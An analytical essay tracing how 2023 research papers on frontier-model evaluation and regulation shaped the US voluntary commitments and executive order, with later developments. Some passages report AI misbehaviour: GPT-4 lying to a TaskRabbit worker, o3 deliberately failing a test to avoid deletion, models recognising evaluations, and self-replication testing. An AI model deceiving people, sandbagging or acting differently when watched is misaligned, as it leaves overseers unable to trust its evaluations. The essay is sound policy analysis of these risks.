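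None of the definitions depends on how a developer releases a model. Under the order, a model still counts as a dual-use foundation model if users receive it with technical safeguards meant to stop them from exploiting its unsafe abilities, so a developer could not escape the definition by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. This provision is important for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can often remove such safeguards with a little fine-tuning. The NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, later adopted the order's definition in its report on open model weights.

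The regulation paper's appendix raises a similar worry about compute, that a developer could release a model trained with slightly less than the threshold and another group could then train it past that threshold. The paper suggested minimal requirements on releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, an idea that the order's definition leaves out. Tim Fist, one of the paper's authors, argued in comments published by CNAS (2023) on the July commitments that there should "probably be guardrails" on wide distribution of a model that people could use to threaten national security. The commitments protect only unreleased weights, so a company could still publish its own model's weights.

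These uncertainties remained after Biden signed the order. When NIST drafted guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models, GovAI asked NIST to clarify which models were in scope, while acknowledging that this was "a considerable task". Several of the regulation paper's authors worked at GovAI. They had written in the paper that its definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and the order's definition was not much more precise.

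### The dispute over "frontier AI"

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than either research paper. Nerlich found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese, where it meant little more than advanced research. The *Oxford English Dictionary* has a 1955 example of "frontier technology", about guided missiles. In 2023, the regulation paper gave the word a new link to danger. Nerlich compared the new meaning to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, because the same word could now suggest a pioneering technology or a threat to humanity.

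Critics objected to who was behind the term as well as to its meaning. Before the British AI summit in November 2023, Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let industry set the agenda. He called most of the risks under discussion imaginary. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, asked for the source of the claim about OpenAI and said the first proper definition he could find was in the regulation paper. He pointed out that most of its 24 authors were from elsewhere. Four did list OpenAI as an affiliation, so the paper was not independent of the company.

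The term "frontier AI" can direct attention to the wrong problems. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Nerlich quotes, argued that looking for risks that might never exist distracts from systems already used in policing, job interviews and courts, many of which are inaccurate or prejudiced. Anderljung and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, writing that regulators should deal urgently with the risks of current systems and that rules for frontier models should be only one part of a broader policy. That answers the charge that they ignored present harms, but it doesn't settle which risks a government with limited time and money should deal with first.

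Other critics dislike the metaphor. *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for rejecting the term altogether. The history of the American frontier includes land grabs and gold rushes, and *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) described the idea of territory up for grabs as giving people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". On this view, a company that calls its work the frontier suggests that nobody else has a claim to what it finds there.

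The main defence of the term is practical. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for discussions of the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that governance should not stop at those models. The alternatives have problems too. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because European legislators were already using it for a wider class. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a licensing regime for "highly capable models", as Claims Journal (2023) reported, which avoids the metaphor but doesn't specify how capable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* found that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. A government official who used "frontier" in 2023 had therefore not necessarily read the regulation paper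 or adopted its meaning.

Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use foundation model" as its legal term. The word "frontier" returned in an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to TechTarget, that order invites companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and so treats advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools, combining two terms that were separate in 2023.

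## What the evaluation paper proposed

Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test frontier models to find out which ones were dangerous. Their definition of a frontier model did not require it to be dangerous.

### The argument

A general-purpose model acquires its abilities during training rather than having each one programmed in. Developers often fail to foresee these abilities, and their methods for steering training are imperfect. Training a model to write code well may therefore also make it good at finding flaws in other people's code, whether or not the developer wanted that.

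Some of these abilities could lead to extreme harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model applies them harmfully without anyone intending it, which researchers call misalignment. Shevlane and colleagues counted a risk as extreme if it could cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage, or severe social and political disruption, such as a war between states. They cited a 2022 survey of researchers in which 36% of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence of concern among researchers, but it doesn't establish how likely such a catastrophe is.

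Shevlane and colleagues concluded that developers should test the model itself and use the results to decide whether to train it, whether to release it and how to protect it. A developer that does not know its model can help build a weapon has little reason to delay release or guard the weights more closely. Very few existing tests looked for risks on this scale. Rules that sort AI by its use, like the "high-risk" applications in the draft EU AI Act, could miss a dangerous model inside a harmless-looking product.

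### Ability and inclination

The paper distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which test a model's harmful abilities, from alignment evaluations, which test its inclinations, such as a tendency to seek power or resist shutdown.

A model can fail one kind of test and pass the other. A model that could write correct instructions for making a nerve agent, but refuses every such request however it is worded, would fail the capability test and pass the alignment test. A model that tries to copy itself to another server whenever its developer plans to shut it down, but never succeeds, would pass the capability test and fail the alignment test.

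GPT-4 came close to the second case in a test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. The model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal this and replied that it had a vision impairment. But the testers found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, the abilities they were testing for. The lie is weak evidence about GPT-4's inclinations because the testers had given it the task. It also took some skill at deception, which is on the paper's list of dangerous capabilities, so the case does not cleanly separate the two kinds of test.

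Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Its developer would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment before deploying it. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be harder to build than tests of dangerous abilities, because a model has to behave well in many different situations. If a chatbot says it does not mind being shut down, researchers can infer little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

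The paper names nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as incomplete.

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and avoid detection once inside |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, keep track of what to withhold, and pass for a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
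| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use political influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or help people build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many dependent steps, and adapt them when something goes wrong |
| AI development | Build dangerous AI systems, adapt existing ones, or speed up the people who do |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
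| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, earn money, rent computing power and run many other AI systems |

The worst scenarios combine several of these capabilities. The model doesn't need to have all of them, because a user, a hired worker or another AI system might supply the missing ones. Self-proliferation was the most specialised capability, and a few researchers were already working on it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called a similar group of abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

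### Testing from before training to after release

Under the paper's process, a developer planning a large model would first test weaker ones, its earlier models and small experimental versions of the new one. It would study how the results change with scale and try to forecast how the full model would perform. The forecast would go into a risk assessment for the training run. Shevlane and colleagues thought an outside auditor or a regulator might eventually have to approve risky runs.

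Researchers would repeat the tests at regular intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should pause training. It could then look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model. The paper advises companies to prepare for pauses by having other work ready for the idle computers and not promising customers a release date.

Before release, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors would test the finished model. The staff know the model's design and have the fullest access to it, while outside researchers would probably work through an API. The auditors would judge whether deployment was safe. Regulators or industry standards could set a minimum time for this testing. The developer would use the results to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, then release it gradually as evidence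 of its safety accumulated. Testing would continue after release, because users find unexpected uses and developers update their models. Even a model that only the company's own engineers use might need testing before they start using it.

Under the proposal, developers would report worrying results to other developers, outside bodies or regulators, and share their risk assessments for criticism before deployment. They would also publish scientific findings and give demonstrations to policymakers. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that governments set up a formal reporting process, require outside audits of highly capable general-purpose models, and make clear in regulation that nobody should deploy a model that poses extreme risks. Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how bad a result would have to be to stop a training run or a release, so officials turning the process into a rule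 would have had to decide that themselves.

The authors revised the paper in September 2023, after the White House announced the commitments. But *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a summary that Google DeepMind published on 25 May, already described the two kinds of test, the outside researchers and auditors, and the use of results in decisions about training, deployment and security. Officials could therefore have read about all of these before July.

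### What developers already did

OpenAI had published an account of outside testing of GPT-4 for dangerous abilities two months before the evaluation paper came out. In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. More than 50 took part, from fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and nuclear risk. Some compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, though many of its answers were too vague to use. Others found that it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them.

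The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested GPT-4 for what the paper would call self-proliferation. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. It investigated whether this system, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for a language model's API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding its traces on a server. GPT-4 was ineffective at self-proliferation, but ARC could not fine-tune it and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

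Shevlane and colleagues mentioned that ARC had also tested Anthropic's model Claude before its wider release, and that Google DeepMind was building tests of manipulation, including a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The paper's authors included Paul Christiano of ARC and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its acknowledgements mention a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations in February 2023.

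The paper therefore organised and extended an existing practice. It proposed testing alignment separately, starting tests before training, and using the results to decide whether to continue. A White House request for outside experts to red-team a model before release, or a mention of models that copy themselves, could have come from OpenAI's earlier testing of GPT-4. A request for separate alignment evaluations, or for developers to pause training after bad results, would be better evidence that the drafters had used the paper.

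Some companies later adopted more of the scheme. In 2024, Google DeepMind launched a framework with continuing tests and "critical capability levels" that call for countermeasures, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. Anthropic (2026) reported an alignment assessment and dangerous capability evaluations in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

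### Limits and hazards that the authors admitted

Shevlane and colleagues described model evaluation as "necessary" but "not sufficient", and they listed several limitations. Harm depends partly on factors outside the model, such as tools that do not exist yet. Nobody can anticipate every route to a catastrophe. Some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on small ones cannot reveal them. There were too few outside auditors, and a good result might give a company false confidence and lead it to release a risky model.

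The remaining limitation is that a model may have properties that testers cannot find. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it performed much better when prompted to reason step by step, so earlier tests had underestimated it. A model might also behave well during a test because it recognises the test, which the paper called deceptive alignment.

Testing can also cause harm. Criminals could train their own models on test questions about weapons, and a published result might show a government that a new kind of weapon is possible. A company that learns it is behind a competitor might spend less time on safety. Developers might also train models just to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to cut emissions only during testing. Even without cheating, if developers keep discarding models that fail, they could end up favoring training methods that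 produce models good at appearing safe.

### Objections to capability tests as a basis for policy

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but not a maximum. A model that fails a dangerous task in testing might still complete it with prompts, tools or training that the testers didn't try. Barnett and Thiergart also thought that evaluations could not reliably forecast what future models will do, and concluded that evaluations should not be the main means of keeping AI safe.

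ARC's later work supports the point about maximums. *ARC Evals new report*, a forum post on its tests of language-model agents, reports that the quality of the prompts and supporting software significantly affected what the agents could do. Fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could also significantly increase the relevant abilities. ARC's inability to fine-tune GPT-4 was therefore a serious gap in its test of that model.

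Shevlane and colleagues could reply that they never proposed relying on tests alone. That is a good answer for a rule that imposes precautions when a test finds danger, but it is less convincing for one that lets a company drop its precautions when a test finds nothing, because testers cannot establish the most a model can do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) offers a partial remedy, which is for regulation to make developers state and defend the assumptions behind safety arguments based on evaluations, since few people have examined them. A regulator could then at least see where a company had assumed that its testers found everything.

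More recently, models have become too good for some of the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had acknowledged this and then proceeded "on the basis of vibes". He argued that if a model passes every test for a dangerous ability, the company should either presume that it has the ability or find better tests. His criticism concerns how companies respond to results and doesn't weaken the case for testing.

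### Whether models recognise a test

In 2023 the idea that a model might behave well only when tested was mostly a prediction. Researchers have since measured how well models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

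These scores are best read as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked the models directly. The method also assumes that the models answered honestly. Counting how often a model mentions a test in its own reasoning gives a lower limit, and these counts vary widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a test in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. Li and colleagues report that for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training.

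Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes work by Anthropic in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its remarks about being evaluated. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which both the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A regulator therefore cannot apply a standard correction to evaluation results.

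Models can also underperform on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a chemistry test in which a hidden note told OpenAI's o3 that its developers would delete high-scoring models. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. Most tests do not give a model such a reason to fail. Anthropic looked for such behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and found no explicit cases, but *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes the company's warning that subtle cases "could easily go undetected".

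The problem is worse for alignment tests. A model that carries out a cyberattack in a test can do so even if it recognised the test, but a model that behaves well in a test it recognised may behave differently elsewhere. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* criticised Anthropic for passing quickly over a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not produce meaningful results because the model was too aware of the evaluation.

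Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish, with each result, a measure of how easily models recognise the test. Regulators could use this to see which results to discount, though it would not fix a bad test. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted researchers to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Outside testers usually cannot examine the internal workings of the leading commercial models, because the companies do not give them the weights.

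## From proposed tests to promised and reported tests

The regulation paper adopted the evaluation paper's two kinds of test and added safety standards that a regulator might one day enforce. Anderljung and colleagues referred readers to the evaluation paper for more detail on testing, so the two papers are not independent on this subject. A White House document that matches both is therefore only slightly stronger evidence of influence than one that matches either alone.

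### The regulation paper's safety standards

Anderljung and colleagues proposed four standards. Developers would assess their models' risks, let outside experts examine the models, release them under rules that depend on the assessed risk, and respond to new information after release.

The risk assessment would cover a model's dangerous capabilities and its controllability, which is how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Tests of controllability might measure how often a model invents facts or check whether it can deceive its evaluators about its abilities. These tests largely overlap with the evaluation paper's alignment evaluations. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities during and immediately after training. A capability would count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm. For example, a chatbot that repeats weapon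 instructions that are already easy to find adds little to that risk.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that outside auditors and red-teamers, some of them from government agencies, examine the model, especially before release. These examiners would need experience with the latest models, realistic access, and enough time and money. Anderljung and colleagues worried that a shallow audit would give false assurance, and they wanted the results published or sent to a regulator.

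The rules for release had four levels, which the paper illustrated with biology:

- A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions would face no extra restrictions.
- An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights, would leave assessors uncertain. Its developer would monitor it carefully, perhaps for 12 months, and might keep the weights from high-risk parties.
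- An assistant that helps create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning.
- An assistant that could design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture should not be released at all, and its developer should consider deleting it.

Shevlane and colleagues did not specify how bad a test result must be to stop a release. The examples in the regulation paper provide at least a rough threshold.

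After release, developers would run a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They would also keep the ability to withdraw a model at short notice, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights.

### What the companies promised

In the first of the July commitments, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, drawing on "independent domain experts". The White House text lists five subjects that would receive "significant attention". Four of them reappeared three months later in the executive order's list of test results that companies had to report until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming.

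| July commitments | Order's interim list | Nearest item in the evaluation paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to entry for weapons | Lower barriers to entry for biological weapons, for non-state actors | Weapons acquisition |
| Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Cyber-offence |
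| System interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events | None |
| Models that copy themselves or "self-replicate" | Self-replication or propagation | Self-proliferation |
| Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | None | None |

The commitments therefore cover only three of the nine dangerous capabilities in the evaluation paper, and leave out deception and persuasion, among others. They also include tool use and bias, which are not on the paper's list. A drafter working from that list would probably have kept more of it, and persuasion in particular would have been easy to explain to politicians.

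The clause on models that copy themselves is the most unusual of the five. Few people outside AI safety research worried about this in 2023, and the White House put "self-replicate" in quotation marks. But the non-profit ARC's test of GPT-4 for this ability was already public. ARC's researchers used the term "autonomous replication", which is closer to the White House's wording than the evaluation paper's "self-proliferation". OpenAI was one of the seven companies making the commitments, so the clause could easily have come from its own testing.

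The companies also promised to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" with one another and with governments, and to publish a report on each significant new model. Each report would include the safety evaluations, with results on dangerous capabilities if they could be disclosed responsibly, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's "fitness for deployment". That phrase implies that a model could be unfit, but the companies did not promise to hold such a model back. They also did not specify how many outsiders would test a model, for how long or with what access.

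"Dangerous capabilities" is the central term of the evaluation paper, so its appearance in the commitments is slight evidence of influence. However, employees of some of the companies co-wrote the paper, and those companies could have brought the term to the negotiations even if no one in the White House had read the paper.

### What the order required

The full text of the order, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists discriminatory outputs, risks of misuse, and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among the flaws that red-teaming might find. The last of these could cover some of what the papers meant by alignment and controllability, since lying about its plans would be an undesirable behaviour in a model. But the definition of red-teaming does not separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and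 the order does not call for a separate test of inclination.

Biden directed the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, to produce guidelines within 270 days, by 26 July 2024, to help developers carry out red-teaming, especially developers of dual-use foundation models. NIST was also to start an initiative on evaluating and auditing capabilities through which AI could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The regulation paper had called for government help with this kind of work because standard tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist. Many others had called for it too, and NIST was an obvious choice because it writes technical standards.

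Under section 4.2(a), companies developing these models had to report how the models performed in red-team testing based on the NIST guidance, and describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives. Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose the requirement. It could therefore take effect about six months before the guidance was due, and the interim list applied until then.

During that period, the order required companies to report the results of "any" relevant red-team testing they had conducted, but it did not require them to test. The leading developers had already promised to test whether their models could help with a biological weapon, so the commitments and the order worked together to some extent. But a company that had not signed the commitments could run no tests, have no results to report, and still comply with the interim rule.

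The order's interim list follows the July commitments closely, covering four of the same subjects in the same sequence and repeating the phrase about barriers to entry. The phrase "real or virtual" probably comes from the order's statutory definition of AI, which refers to systems that influence "real or virtual environments". A drafter could have written the whole list from the commitments and the statute, without using either research paper.

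The interim list also omits deception, although evading human control by deception is one of the three dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A developer whose model met the definition because it was good at deceiving people would therefore have had no specific duty to report tests of that ability during the interim period. The mismatch suggests that drafters based the definition and the testing list on different materials. If the regulation paper influenced the definition, that influence does not seem to have extended to the list.

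The order also gave testing work to other agencies. The Energy Department was to build tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. This resembles the papers' proposal that developers forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it, but the order did not call for developers to do so. The Department of Homeland Security was to consult outside model evaluators, among others, and report to the president on weapons risks.

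### What carried over

The papers and the White House documents agree most about what to test and least about what should happen after a bad result.

| Proposal in the papers | July commitments | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Promised for major releases | Companies report results |
| Test during training | No | No, but companies report on training in progress |
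| Test alignment or controllability separately | No | No |
| Use outside testers | Promised | Not required of companies |
| Give outside testers enough time and access | Not specified | Not specified |
| Let the results decide whether to release a model | No | No, but companies describe their safety measures |
| Repeat tests after release | No, but companies reward people who report flaws | No, but monitoring is a stated principle |
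| Share results with the government | In general terms | Required |
| Publish results | Promised, with exceptions | Not required |

The missing rule on release matters most, because the papers proposed that developers test models to decide what to do with them. Under the order, a company could have reported that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, described a filter it had added, and released the model the next day without breaching the reporting requirement.

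This omission is weak evidence against influence. Officials may have read the proposal and decided they could not use it. Seven competing companies were unlikely to sign a promise that might stop their next product, and the law Biden used to require reports gave him no obvious power to forbid a release. The idea was not obscure. In a survey of 51 experts cited by the regulation paper, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

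The lack of a separate alignment test is harder to explain by politics. Promising one would have committed the companies to little, since the commitments set no pass mark for any test. A drafter who knew the evaluation paper well would have known that it treats capability and alignment as separate questions. The simplest explanation is that the people who wrote the testing clauses were thinking of red-teaming as companies already practised it.

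One phrase in the order even conflicts with the evaluation paper's advice. The order lists "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests" among the safety measures that companies should describe. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that developers might train models to pass tests without making the models safer. The drafters presumably meant improvements in safety, but someone with that warning in mind would probably have worded the clause differently.

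### Other sources for the testing language

The White House had endorsed red-teaming before either paper came out. On 4 May 2023, 20 days before the evaluation paper appeared, it announced that leading AI companies would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in August. So officials did not need the papers to learn about the method or the term. A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), also connected the testing commitment with a meeting that May at which Biden urged AI executives to take responsibility for the safety of their products.

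NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI, was another source. EPIC, a privacy group, noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that NIST had released the framework six months before the commitments. Both White House documents name the framework, and the order directed NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI. The regulation paper cites it too, so it is a shared source of the general language of assessing and managing risk. It is a less likely source of the concern about models that copy themselves, because NIST wrote it for AI systems of every kind.

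Existing company practice best explains the list of testing areas in the White House commitments. WilmerHale wrote that many AI companies already did red-teaming. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological and cyber risk, self-replication and bias. Its published account also included a section on how GPT-4 interacts with other systems, which described a tester connecting the model to chemistry tools. Tool use is the only security item in the commitments with no counterpart on the evaluation paper's list, so its presence in OpenAI's account makes company practice a more likely source than the paper.

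The papers may still have contributed. The evaluation paper may have convinced officials that these tests mattered for national security, or reassured them that researchers from several companies agreed the tests were needed. But in the same survey of 51 experts, 98% thought developers should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities before release, and the same share favoured outside audits and red-teaming, so officials could have heard similar advice from almost any expert they asked. The testing clauses would probably have looked much the same without either paper.

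### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had carried out external red-teaming. A company got a point only if its own public documents, available by 31 December 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

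| Joined | Companies and scores |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% |

The average score was about 53%. On red-teaming, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered all the risk areas in the commitment. They were also the only companies to get the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreements giving a federal institute direct access to their models. Every company reported its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attributed this partly to market forces, since companies have an incentive to advertise what their products can do.

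The companies did worst at showing how they protected model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual scores they describe fit the lower figure.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Many got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make models that produce either. The scores also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Some points may be missing for innocent reasons, since the companies had promised public reports only in the sixth commitment, and publishing the details of a security system can weaken it.

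The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The July signatories scored much higher than the later ones, and Wang and colleagues suspected this was because the July signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the first companies scored high partly because they had promised to do what they were already doing. That would also fit the view that the testing clauses came more from company practice than from the research papers. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, so that others could judge what had changed.

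### Government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their extra point for agreements they signed in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST in 2023. These voluntary agreements put into practice the regulation paper's suggestion that outside red-teamers could include government experts.

Government testing continued after Trump revoked the order. In June 2025 his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Commerce Secretary presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the center kept testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

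On 5 May 2026, NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied model versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how well it refuses. The evaluation paper had recommended assessing capability this way, by assuming that someone would misuse the model.

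The agreements were voluntary, and the center had no permanent legal standing. Tom's Hardware also mentioned reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 was milder. It invited companies to give the government early access but let them decline. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that regulators set a minimum time for outside testing, whereas the order set a maximum of 30 days.

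Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later reported that the administration had not released the text. Nobody outside the process could therefore check whether the framework specified any consequence for a bad result.

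By October, the administration had also dropped its request that American developers withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. British testers offer a second opinion, which is useful if one government's testers come under political pressure.

That worry became more concrete in November 2026. By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics cited in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the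 president could bring the center more attention and money. The center had no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The center was still helping to develop tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a signatory of the commitments, tested about 30 leading models on them. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognised that the information could be misused. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them, which addresses one of the hazards in the evaluation paper.

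But the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The regulation paper had allowed for testers to send sensitive results to a regulator instead of publishing them. That arrangement depends on a regulator that can act on them, but the center could only advise.

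## The compute threshold of 10^26 operations

A developer can work out how much compute a model's training will take before it starts, but no one can test the model until it is at least partly trained. A government that wants early notice of dangerous models therefore has a reason to sort them by training compute. The regulation paper and the executive order both used the figure of 10²⁶ operations for this purpose. This is the most exact match between the two documents, but it may not be better evidence of borrowing than a similar phrase, because several people can arrive at the same round number separately.

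### The figure in the regulation paper

Anderljung and colleagues used the figure three times, always tentatively. In the main text, they suggested that regulators could begin with models trained using "some very large amount" of compute. In a footnote, they explained that this might mean more compute than had been used to train any model so far, and they gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an amount that would qualify, citing Our World in Data's chart of notable AI systems.

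Anderljung and colleagues mention the number again in an appendix on legal definitions, where one option is to treat every foundation model trained with more than, for example, 10²⁶ FLOP as potentially dangerous. They mention it a third time in discussing the exemption for small and academic developers, where they estimated that a developer would have to spend nearly $100 million or more on compute to reach the threshold.

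A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could serve as a trigger, which brings every model that crosses it under the rules, or as an exemption line, which keeps out every model below it but does not necessarily bring in those above it. Anderljung and colleagues did not choose between these uses, and wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" on how to identify training that might produce a dangerous model.

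The first version of the paper, from 6 July 2023, already contains the figure, so the researchers cannot have copied it from the finished order. The fourth version keeps the figure.

### The limits in the order

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies would have to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the secretary did so, section 4.2(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), applied the reporting rules to:

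- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, if the training used mainly biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins;
- any cluster of machines in a single data centre with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

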